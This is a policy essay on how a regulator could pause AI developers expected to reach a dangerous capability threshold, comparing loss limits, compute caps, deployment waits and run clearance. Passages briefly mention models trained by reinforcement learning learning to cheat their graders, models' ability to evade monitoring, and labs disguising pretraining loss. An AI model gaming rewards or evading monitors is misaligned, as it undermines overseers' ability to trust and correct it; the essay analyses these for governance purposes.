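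One of the framework's optional safeguards would go further and prevent an agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an independent finding that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect companies from an arbitrary regulator, but it would also rule out forward-looking coverage, which depends on someone's assessment of a model that doesn't exist yet.

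In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they fly. Amodei acknowledged that more aggressive rules might become necessary if the systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them. By November, Amodei's proposals also covered training and internal use.

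### Companies that will soon be gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 3, a company meets one of the conditions for being a gatekeeper if it has an entrenched and durable position, or if it is "foreseeable" that it will have one in the near future. Markets for online services can tip quickly toward one company, and by the time its position is secure, it may be too late to restore competition. The case for stopping Birch before it crosses the threshold also rests on the concern that acting afterward may be too late.

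Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission ordinarily designates a company as a gatekeeper if it meets numerical thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU, for three years. A company that meets them can argue that it isn't a gatekeeper, much as a provider can contest a classification under the AI Act. The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, after a market investigation. It considers the company's size, how hard it is for users to leave and the advantages the company gets from its data. It must also take foreseeable developments into account, including planned mergers.

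A company that is only expected to become entrenched faces fewer duties. Article 17 lets the Commission choose from just nine of a much longer set of provisions, including duties to let businesses offer better prices elsewhere and to let users take their data to a competitor. The Commission may impose only what is appropriate and necessary to prevent the company from becoming entrenched "by unfair means".

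Those last words limit the comparison. The Act doesn't stop a company from growing, or even from becoming dominant, as long as it competes fairly. An equivalent rule for AI would let Birch build a model as capable as Alder's if it had adequate safeguards, and would only stop it from crossing the threshold without them. A pause that forbids Birch to cross the threshold at all goes well beyond what Article 17 allows.

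The Commission relied partly on a forecast when it designated Apple's iPadOS in April 2024. The service had fewer users than the ordinary threshold required, but the Commission noted that the number was close to the threshold and likely to rise. It also found that users and app developers were already locked in. Apple had to comply with the full set of duties rather than receiving the lighter treatment in Article 17. The expected growth only supplemented evidence about the present, so the decision is a weaker precedent for binding Birch than it first appears.

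### The polar bear

The US Endangered Species Act makes a similar distinction in time. An endangered species is in danger of extinction, and a threatened species is likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future". The Act's prohibitions on harming endangered animals apply automatically. For threatened animals, the government writes the rules it considers necessary, which can include fewer prohibitions, though for decades the Fish and Wildlife Service gave most of them the same protection by default. Both kinds of listing must rest solely on the best scientific and commercial data available.

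On 15 May 2008, the Service listed the polar bear as threatened. There were still about 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears, so the decision depended on a projection. The Service reasoned that the bears need sea ice to hunt seals, that the ice was shrinking, and that climate change would shrink it enough to endanger the species by mid-century.

It set the foreseeable future at 45 years, which was about three generations of bears and roughly how far ahead the climate models were reliable. The models' results were broadly similar up to mid-century whatever the emissions assumptions, but diverged after that.

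The Service relied less on the weaker parts of its evidence. It forecast the ice using several climate models and decades of observation. For the number of bears, it had two newer models from the US Geological Survey, one of which depended on the judgment of a single expert. The Service used these for the general direction and size of the decline and didn't rely on their exact figures.

Alaska and hunting groups challenged the listing as too speculative, while environmental groups argued that the bear was already endangered. A trial court upheld the Service's decision in 2011, as did the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2013. The appeals judges rejected complaints about the population models and the 45-year horizon, and they didn't require the Service to attach a numerical probability to "likely". They reviewed whether the Service had considered the evidence and explained each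 step from the evidence to its conclusion, without making a forecast of their own.

US courts would probably review an AI regulator's decisions somewhat differently today. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, although they still give its technical judgments considerable weight. If Congress wanted a regulator to bind companies "expected" to cross a threshold, it would be wise to define "expected" in the statute.

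Less was also at stake in the listing than would be in an order to Birch. The rule that accompanied the listing mostly kept existing protections for marine mammals, and it didn't use the Act to restrict greenhouse gas emissions from outside the bears' range. So although the court accepted a forecast about the effects of warming, the listing did little to limit the emissions causing it. An order to Birch would halt the activity being forecast, at great cost to the company, so judges might well examine the evidence more closely.

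### Drafting a power over expected followers

The two statutes suggest that a company expected to cross the threshold should have fewer duties than one that already has. Alder has a dangerous model to secure and may have to restrict its own staff's use of the model, while an order to Birch need only address its planned run. The "appropriate and necessary" test from the Digital Markets Act would suit this purpose. The regulator would have to explain, for example, why Birch had to stop its pretraining run if limiting later reinforcement learning would keep it below the threshold.

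The law should also specify which evidence counts. For Birch this might be its training plans, tests of its unfinished model and the record of comparable runs. As the Service did with the polar bear, the regulator could separate the parts of a forecast it trusts from the rest. It might be confident that Birch will finish a run of a certain size by 20 April but much less sure that the resulting model could break into a hospital network. The regulator could set out both judgments in a written decision, along with the forecast horizon and the probability the law requires. Birch could then challenge a particular step, as Alaska did, and a court could check the reasoning without understanding all of machine learning.

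Wording like that in the AI Act or the Commerce Department's proposal would be a good start for a disclosure rule. The two-week deadline suits this purpose better than a quarterly report, because a quarter is longer than Birch's entire lag. The notice would also need to cover more than computing power. Anthropic expects that the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and a fixed computing threshold would then miss some training runs that could produce such a model.

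Forecasts about polar bears draw on published research that other scientists can check, but the best evidence about Birch is confidential and comes from Birch itself. Birch can also respond to a forecast, which a bear can't. It can split a run into smaller ones, move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or delay a test whose result would bring it under the pause. A regulator could reduce the problem by counting related runs together and deciding for itself when to test, but its forecasts would still tend to be less reliable than the Service's forecast of the ice.

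The greatest difference is speed. Environmentalists petitioned for the polar bear's listing in February 2005. The Service took more than three years to decide, and the appeals court ruled eight years after the petition. That delay was tolerable because the bear population was expected to decline over 45 years. European regulators are faster, but the Digital Markets Act still gives the Commission about 12 months to investigate an emerging gatekeeper, and the iPadOS investigation took almost eight months. Even the ordinary route, which relies on numbers and requires no forecast, allows 45 working days for a decision, or about 63 calendar days, which is longer than the 60 days Birch is from the threshold.

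An AI regulator would therefore have to do most of its preparation before the trigger. It could collect plans continuously, settle its forecasting method in advance and keep an up-to-date assessment of each developer, so that on 1 March it only had to apply a decision it had largely prepared. It would also need the power to act first and justify the order afterwards. The Endangered Species Act allows an emergency listing that takes effect immediately and expires after 240 days unless the government completes the normal procedure. Anthropic's framework similarly includes provisional measures for imminent catastrophic risks, which lapse after a set period if a court doesn't uphold them. A 240-day order against Birch would outlast Alder's entire pause, so the period would have to be much shorter. A provisional order of two or three weeks would give the regulator time to publish its evidence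 and a court time to hear Birch's objections, and if the forecast turned out to be poor, the interruption would be brief.

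## Choosing what a covered developer may not do

Even if the regulator can issue Birch a provisional order on 1 March, it still has to decide what the order forbids. An order to stop all AI work would end Birch's service to customers as well as its research, and an order not to build a dangerous model would leave Birch guessing which model that might be. Birch's engineers need a limit they can apply to the jobs running on their chips. The limit also affects how far apart Alder and Birch will be when the pause ends.

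### Freeze or ceiling

A *freeze* stops every covered developer from advancing beyond its present capability, while a *ceiling* lets every developer advance up to one common limit. A freeze on 1 March would keep Birch 60 days behind Alder for the whole pause. Under a ceiling set just below the threshold, Birch could make up nearly all of those 60 days, and Cedar could make up 90 days of its one-year lag.

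So a freeze favors Alder. The government would be protecting a lead that Alder might otherwise have lost, and Birch could fairly complain that Alder had earned this protection by being the first to build something dangerous. But Alder would be more willing to report a bad test result if it could keep its lead after reporting. Under a ceiling, Alder would lose its lead by reporting honestly, and the two companies would be almost level when the pause ended. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, level teams take no precautions at all.

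Compliance with a freeze is easier to measure, because the regulator only has to compare each developer's new model with its own previous one. A ceiling needs a scale that works across companies, and developers don't yet have a good one. But a freeze forbids a lot of harmless work. If it covered Cedar, Cedar couldn't build a model as good as the ones Alder has been selling for months. A ceiling forbids only the dangerous step, so it would more easily pass a test like the "appropriate and necessary" one in the Digital Markets Act. The ceiling's narrower scope probably outweighs the damage to Alder's lead if the pause lasts 90 days, but it might not if the pause lasts a year, because Alder would then have little reason to report anything.

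### Why not put the ceiling on everyone?

The best objection to forward-looking coverage is that a ceiling on every company would make it unnecessary. If the law forbids every company to train a model past the threshold, the regulator doesn't have to decide that Birch is a fast follower and Cedar isn't. Both can do what they like below the limit. Neither can complain that a forecaster singled it out, and if Cedar suddenly speeds up, the law already applies to it. Amodei's proposed block on dangerous models works much like this.

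Even under the universal ceiling, someone still has to predict, before a training run ends, whether the resulting model will be above the limit. The run doesn't stop by itself at the threshold, and a regulator that waits for the finished model can't prevent it from being built. The ceiling therefore replaces a forecast about Birch with a forecast about Birch's run, which relies on much the same evidence.

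It also requires that forecast for every developer. An inspector would need to see Cedar's plans, test its unfinished models and watch its chips, even though Cedar is a year away. Competent evaluators are scarce, and inspecting Cedar would leave them less time for Birch. A regulator could reasonably apply the same ceiling to everyone and require advance checks only from developers close to it. This is still forward-looking coverage, but a listed company would face inspections rather than an automatic stop, so a mistaken forecast would harm it less.

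### Banning new large runs

The simplest restriction bars a covered developer from starting a pretraining run above a certain size. A run that occupies tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide, so the ban is fairly easy to enforce. But Birch could still finish its current run, improve its existing models with reinforcement learning, and look for methods that get the same result from a smaller run.

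OpenAI's history suggests that these gaps are large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training done after pretraining. A ban on bigger pretraining runs would not have prevented most of that progress.

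A short delay to pretraining may also achieve very little if other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even a week would be much shorter than the six-week delay to pretraining.

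### The debate over a loss limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting how good pretraining gets instead of how big it is. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the fragments of a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that really came next, so lower is better. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

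OpenAI measures loss on its own program code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when the company's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

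Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would agree on the first limit and the work needed to pass it, then set later limits in the same way.

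A loss limit is a ceiling that would appeal to a regulator dealing with Birch because engineers can measure loss during a run. Birch could train until it neared the limit and then stop, and nobody would have to predict in January where the run would end up in April. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the proposal's most prominent critic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

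Pachocki raised four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure isn't tied to any test of danger that a developer could act on.
- It doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

The comparison problem comes partly from the way companies cut up text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per fragment. Suppose Alder and Birch have models that predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If Birch divides the passage into 1,000 fragments, its average loss per fragment is 0.90. If Alder divides it into 1,300, its average is 0.69. A limit of 0.70 would stop Alder but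 let Birch train much further, although their models are equally good.

Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard. Companies' figures still wouldn't be fully comparable, because each company tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve with a warning that only the slopes are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily make one test set for everybody. Until it does, a loss limit works better for a freeze than for a ceiling, because a company's own figures are comparable with one another.

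Kaplan's reply on 4 December concentrates on three drawbacks, starting with reinforcement learning. It compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale made by the research group Epoch AI that merges many benchmarks into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
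|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of changes made after pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

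These examples come from a time when reinforcement learning was new and improving quickly, so they may overstate the problem today. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and a loss limit would restrain that progress. Still, a regulator that set a loss limit in 2024 would have missed the most important advance of the period.

Kaplan next objects that companies could cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, summarizes the point: a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Larsen and colleagues give a comic example in which a developer trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would then give every Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too.

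An auditor would notice a missing letter, but there are subtler tricks. For instance, a company might train its model to predict several fragments at once, and it could be unclear whether that was cheating or just a better method. Auditors might have to read the training code and give the model extra training to bring out skills the company had hidden. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, though easy enough for a company that sets out to do it.

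The remaining drawback of limiting only pretraining is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained on badly designed tasks can learn to cheat the grader, or to reach its goal by means nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is the most troubling of Kaplan's, because it implies that a limit could make models less safe while appearing to work. But oaoage reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

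Kaplan would keep the loss figures and add measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability measure would have caught o3, but it would also bring back the forecasting problem, because nobody can measure a model's final capability during pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a loss limit, even on its own. They analyze a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and conclude that it would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down. They think cheating could lead to better rules, and that leaving out later training makes the limit incomplete but not harmful. They want an independent party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's essay doesn't provide for. They also concede that later training alone may be enough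 to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable models despite the limit.

For Birch, a loss limit would work best as an alarm. If the loss on its current run falls faster than planned, the regulator has a good reason to reassess Birch. A loss above the limit shouldn't count as proof that Birch is below the danger threshold.

### Overhang

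Larsen and colleagues' biggest reservation about the loss limit is *overhang*, progress that builds up unused during a pause and can be put to use quickly when the pause ends or someone breaks it. Suppose Birch's researchers spend the 90 days learning to train an equally good model with half the computing power. On day 91, Birch can start a run that is effectively twice as large as the one it gave up. It might go from well below the threshold to far above it without building any models in between for its safety staff to study. Anyone who steals the new methods during the pause can use them at once.

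Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers this kind of outcome a reason to prefer slower development to a pause, calling it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume from a worse position. But slowing down doesn't avoid the problem, because almost every proposal creates some overhang, as Larsen and colleagues point out. A cap on research computing leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a ban on using new models internally leaves capable models ready for use when the ban ends. A loss limit creates slightly less overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because developers can keep using their best ideas in later training.

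They argue that overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time did good. That seems right, and by this test a short pause seems unlikely to be harmful. At worst, ninety days of research on methods would put Birch back near the path it would have followed without the pause, after three months in which it had no dangerous model. The regulator can reduce the jump by raising the ceiling in steps when the pause ends. It could also restrict research into better pretraining methods, and Larsen and colleagues would like to add this restriction to Pachocki's limit. But the regulator would then have to inspect thousands of small experiments as well as a few large runs.

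### Capping the computing power spent on research

A cap on computing power would slow both the experiments and the large runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research and moving the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. In the paper's example, capability research starts with 64 percent and customers with 19 percent. Cutting capability research to about 20 percent raises the customers' share to 51 percent.

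Under Larsen and Dean's definition, anything that improves capabilities counts toward the cap, including work that also improves safety. This covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, the AI assistants that help with either, and answers given to customers if the company later trains on them. They admit that the definition has many unclear cases.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year. The estimate assumes that companies report their computing accurately and can't use supposedly harmless work to advance capabilities. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in the details and doubt that a year would be enough to make AI safe. They would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

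Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. Cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of the company's computing power leaves it with slightly less than a quarter of what it had. If the company's total doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of two countries, research regains its old amount of computing power after about 12.6 months. The agreement may be partly luck, since progress also depends on people and ideas. By this arithmetic, a fixed percentage keeps research about a year behind where it would have been, and the delay doesn't keep growing unless the regulator lowers the cap.

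Where the computing power goes matters too. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, with a limit on how much service customers can lose. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research gives a probability within one percentage point of that. In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the freed computing power goes to customers instead of safety research, which on Gan's figures may give up much of the possible benefit.

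The policy Gan favors wouldn't help the regulator with Birch, however, because it doesn't change when capabilities arrive. Birch would still cross the threshold on 30 April, but with more safety research done.

A cap doesn't guarantee a later date for Birch either. It limits a company's total research but lets the company choose which projects to keep. If Birch's run needs only 12 percent of its computing power, Birch can obey a 15 percent cap by cancelling nearly everything else, and still finish on schedule. Those cancellations would hurt Birch badly over a year, but they might make no difference in the 60 days that matter here.

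### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days would slow research by delaying researchers' access to the newest tools. The text Lifland quotes would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish ordinary AI assistance, such as writing code to filter data, from models that build their successors with no human involvement.

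Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay an AI able to fully automate AI research by about two months, and an AI able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with a wide spread, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models, so a company could release a series of modest upgrades and perhaps never have to wait. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out, the estimated delays fall to about two weeks for the first kind of AI and four weeks for the second.

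The AI Futures Project made the estimates for both the wait and the compute cap, which makes them easier to compare, although they concern different milestones. By its estimates, the cap gains considerably more time. In a fuller comparison, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more lasting, structural benefits. They also consider replacing the wait with a fixed capability level above which no model may help with AI research.

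Neither kind of rule stops Birch from having a dangerous model. Under Amodei's wait, Birch could finish its run, cross the threshold and even sell the model if other rules allowed it. A thief could take the weights on the first day. The wait is a way to keep one dangerous model from quickly leading to a worse one, so it is more useful for Alder, which already has such a model, than for Birch.

All these limits depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An order would therefore need outside auditing. Such auditing could build on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how the company divides its computing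 power.

### Clearing each run in advance

Under a clearance rule, Birch may not start or continue a large run until the regulator approves it. The regulator could review the whole plan, including the data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the security around the weights, instead of relying on one number. It could also attach conditions, such as allowing Birch to pretrain a model but not to train it on hacking tasks, which would keep the model further from a threshold based on breaking into a hospital network.

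Requiring clearance also means that when the evidence is unclear, most runs stop, because Birch has to show that its run will stay below the threshold. Most would go ahead if the regulator instead had to prove that a run would produce a dangerous model. Birch has better information, so it makes some sense to ask it to make the case, but a cautious official could keep a company waiting indefinitely by repeatedly demanding more tests. A short deadline, after which the run may proceed unless the regulator gives written reasons against it, would be a reasonable protection.

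Amodei would let the government block internal training only through a well-defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, calls restrictions on creating too-capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI, because they hold back the models but not the research behind them. Stein-Perlman would cap research computing instead.

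For a policy lasting years, that is a strong argument. The order to Birch has a narrower purpose, which is to keep one more dangerous model from appearing within 90 days, and here clearance does best:

| Order to Birch on 1 March | What happens to the run due to end on 20 April | What Birch can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No new large runs | It finishes on time | Reinforcement learning on the finished model |
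| Loss limit | It stops if its loss reaches the limit | Reinforcement learning on any model above the limit |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | It finishes on time if Birch puts its remaining research computing into it | A few other projects, at most |
| 90-day wait | It finishes on time, but the model can't help with research until 19 July | Further training, and release if other rules permit |
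| Clearance for each run | It stops until the regulator approves it | Experiments too small to need clearance |

Clearance should cover large reinforcement learning runs as well as pretraining. Otherwise, Birch could use reinforcement learning to take an older model across the threshold. If the pause is likely to last much longer than 90 days, the regulator could also cap compute to limit the overhang from small experiments.

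### Runs already under way

On 1 March, Birch is 50 days into a 100-day run. The pause should cover this run, even though Birch has spent a great deal of money and broken no rule, because the run is expected to take Birch to the threshold. Exempting work in progress would also give every developer a reason to start early and finish fast.

The naval powers faced this problem at the Washington conference of 1921–22. On 12 November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap nearly all the battleships they were building, along with many old ones, and build no more for ten years. Hughes counted the *Mutsu*, one of Japan's most powerful battleships, among the unfinished ships. Japan answered that the ship was complete because its navy had commissioned it on 24 October, less than three weeks before Hughes's proposal. Japan had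 known since the summer that a conference was coming, and American and British officials suspected that the ship wasn't finished.

Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, partly because ordinary people, including schoolchildren, had donated money to build it. The United States and Britain let Japan keep it if it gave up an older battleship instead. In return, the United States completed two more modern battleships and Britain got permission to build two new ones, though both countries had to scrap older ships.

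Something similar could easily happen with AI. If the regulator exempted Birch's run because it was half done, Alder would ask to finish one too, and so would any company that could say it had started. Announcing in January that models finished by 1 March were exempt would be worse, because Birch would move every available chip to the run. The regulator can remove most of the incentive to rush by basing the order on what a run is likely to produce, regardless of when it began, and by covering finished models that are equivalent to Alder's.

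There are three ways to deal with the run itself.

**Stopping the training run** would be much less wasteful than scrapping a battleship, because developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training and can resume from the latest one. Birch would lose time and perhaps some customers, but hardly any of the training it had paid for. It could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

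The regulator could let Birch finish the model on schedule but forbid anyone to use the weights until the pause ended. But the dangerous model would then exist, so someone could steal it, and Birch could start using it the day the pause ended. This option makes sense only if Birch's security is very good and the danger comes almost entirely from using the model.

The regulator could let the developer finish the training run and test the model. It would then learn whether its forecast was right, which it could not learn by stopping the run. But it would be allowing what the order was meant to prevent, and if the forecast was right, there would be a second dangerous model to guard.

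For a run that will probably cross the threshold, stopping at the next checkpoint is the best default. Evaluators can use the two or three weeks of a provisional order to test that checkpoint. They would first have to give it some reinforcement learning, under tight security, because without it a half-trained model may show few of the skills it will have later. If the model still does badly on the tests, Birch could resume training in stages of perhaps ten days, with a test after each, so that the regulator only has to predict the next ten days instead of the remaining 50. Finishing the run and then testing suits a run like Cedar's better, because the forecast gives little reason to expect a dangerous result.

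## Finding out how far behind each developer is and what it plans

The example assumes that Birch is 60 days behind Alder and that Cedar is a year behind. An order to Birch depends on both figures, and a real regulator would have to work them out. Public test scores would show that Cedar is well behind, but they are too imprecise to show how far behind Birch is, and they don't cover the run that ends on 20 April. The regulator would need information from inside the company to learn about that run.

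### From a score gap to a lag

The usual method takes two models' scores on one scale, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), and divides the gap by the speed at which scores have been rising. Only differences on the ECI mean anything, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula is

lag in years = (leader's score − follower's score) / points gained per year.

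Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the model had scored a record 174. The previous best was 169, scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, OpenAI was slightly over four months behind (5/14 of a year).

On 17 November, eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable. Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so OpenAI must have finished or nearly finished Astra by the time the formula put the company four months behind. A regulator that relied on the formula on 9 November would have concluded that it could pause Anthropic for 90 days and safely let OpenAI continue.

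The arithmetic was correct, but it used scores from released models, and a rival's next model may be months into training or already in use by its staff. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes such a model at Anthropic too, an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview, the best of the known models, scored 54.8 percent. Anyone judging Anthropic by its products last summer would have underestimated its progress.

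The yearly growth rate used to convert a score gap into months is also uncertain. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress. On three of them, two straight lines fitted best, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. If scores were now rising by 28 points a year instead of 14, a 5-point gap would equal only about two months.

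The formula assumes that the follower moves as fast as the frontier. That is reasonable for Birch, but probably not for a company with far fewer chips.

Even with a perfect divisor, the scores are too imprecise to measure a gap as small as Birch's. At 14 points a year, Birch's 60-day lag is 2.3 points. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the top model in December 2025, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, three times the width of that gap. The regulator could use the ECI to tell that Cedar, 14 points back, is well behind Alder, but not to tell reliably whether Birch is behind Alder at all.

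### The latest published lags

The newest comparison of US and Chinese models uses a different scale, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Fable 5.2 led on 8 December with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten top places, the lowest of which scored 51, so Meta and xAI had no model in the top ten.

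The 18-point gap is hard to convert into months. In a little over a month, the best US score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Gaining 18 points would take about three months at the US pace and more than a year and a half at the Chinese pace, but a month is too short to establish either pace.

The gap was only 4 points in January, but some of the increase since then comes from changes to the test. The current version gives more weight to complex agent tasks and non-public questions, and Chinese models do worse on these.

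Other figures from 2026 suggest that the gap is narrowing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the larger problem is that percentages like these don't convert into time. Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra was also 3 percent of its score, which corresponded to four months on the ECI.

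For most other comparisons, the ECI scores from December 2025 at least have the merit of putting everyone on one scale:

| Comparison | Date | Gap | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 5 ECI points | 4 months |
| OpenAI behind Anthropic | 17 November 2026 | Roughly none | Roughly none |
| Best Chinese model behind best US model | 8 December 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis points | 3 months to over 18 months |
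| OpenAI behind Google | December 2025 | 2.0 ECI points | 2 months |
| Anthropic behind Google | December 2025 | 4.1 ECI points | 3.5 months |
| xAI behind Google | December 2025 | 6.6 ECI points | 5.5 months |
| Best Chinese and best open-weight models behind Google | December 2025 | 8.7 ECI points | 7.5 months |

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. In December 2025, the best one, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, performed about as well as the best Chinese model of any kind.

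A second way to estimate the lag in the last row is to find when a US model first scored as high as the follower does now. OpenAI's o3 passed Qwen3's score in April 2025, so by mid-December the open-weight models were eight months behind, close to the 7.5 months that the division gives. But Qwen3 came out only 100 days after o3. By this method, a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, then drops suddenly. A regulator's estimate would therefore depend heavily on whether it measured just before or just after a release.

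The 2025 lags also went out of date quickly. Anthropic was third then but held the record eleven months later. A regulator could use published lags to decide which companies to inspect, but shouldn't use them to decide which company to stop.

### What the regulator has to ask for

Five kinds of information would let it do better. Companies already collect most of it for their own purposes.

| Information | Who holds it | How to check it |
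|---|---|---|
| Planned runs, with their size and start dates | Research managers and whoever approves the budget | Compare the plans with board papers, chip reservations and statements to investors |
| Computing power on order | The company, its chip suppliers and its cloud providers | Ask the suppliers for their copies of the contracts |
| Results of small trial runs | The pretraining team | Read the experiment logs and have the company repeat a run that the inspector picks |
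| Scores of internal models | The testing team | Repeat the tests on the saved weights, with questions the company hasn't seen |
| Share of research done by AI | Engineering managers, in records of code and agent activity | Recalculate the share from a sample of the records |

The trial runs are probably the most valuable. Before committing tens of thousands of chips, a developer trains a series of much smaller models, fits a curve to their losses and uses it to predict what the large run will achieve. So Birch already had its own forecast of the April model in January. Companies guard this material closely. Kaplan writes that labs rarely share even their pretraining loss curves, which contain much less detail.

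Outside estimates can't replace the records of computing power. Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A duty to report planned runs above that size, like those in the laws discussed earlier, would have missed those models.

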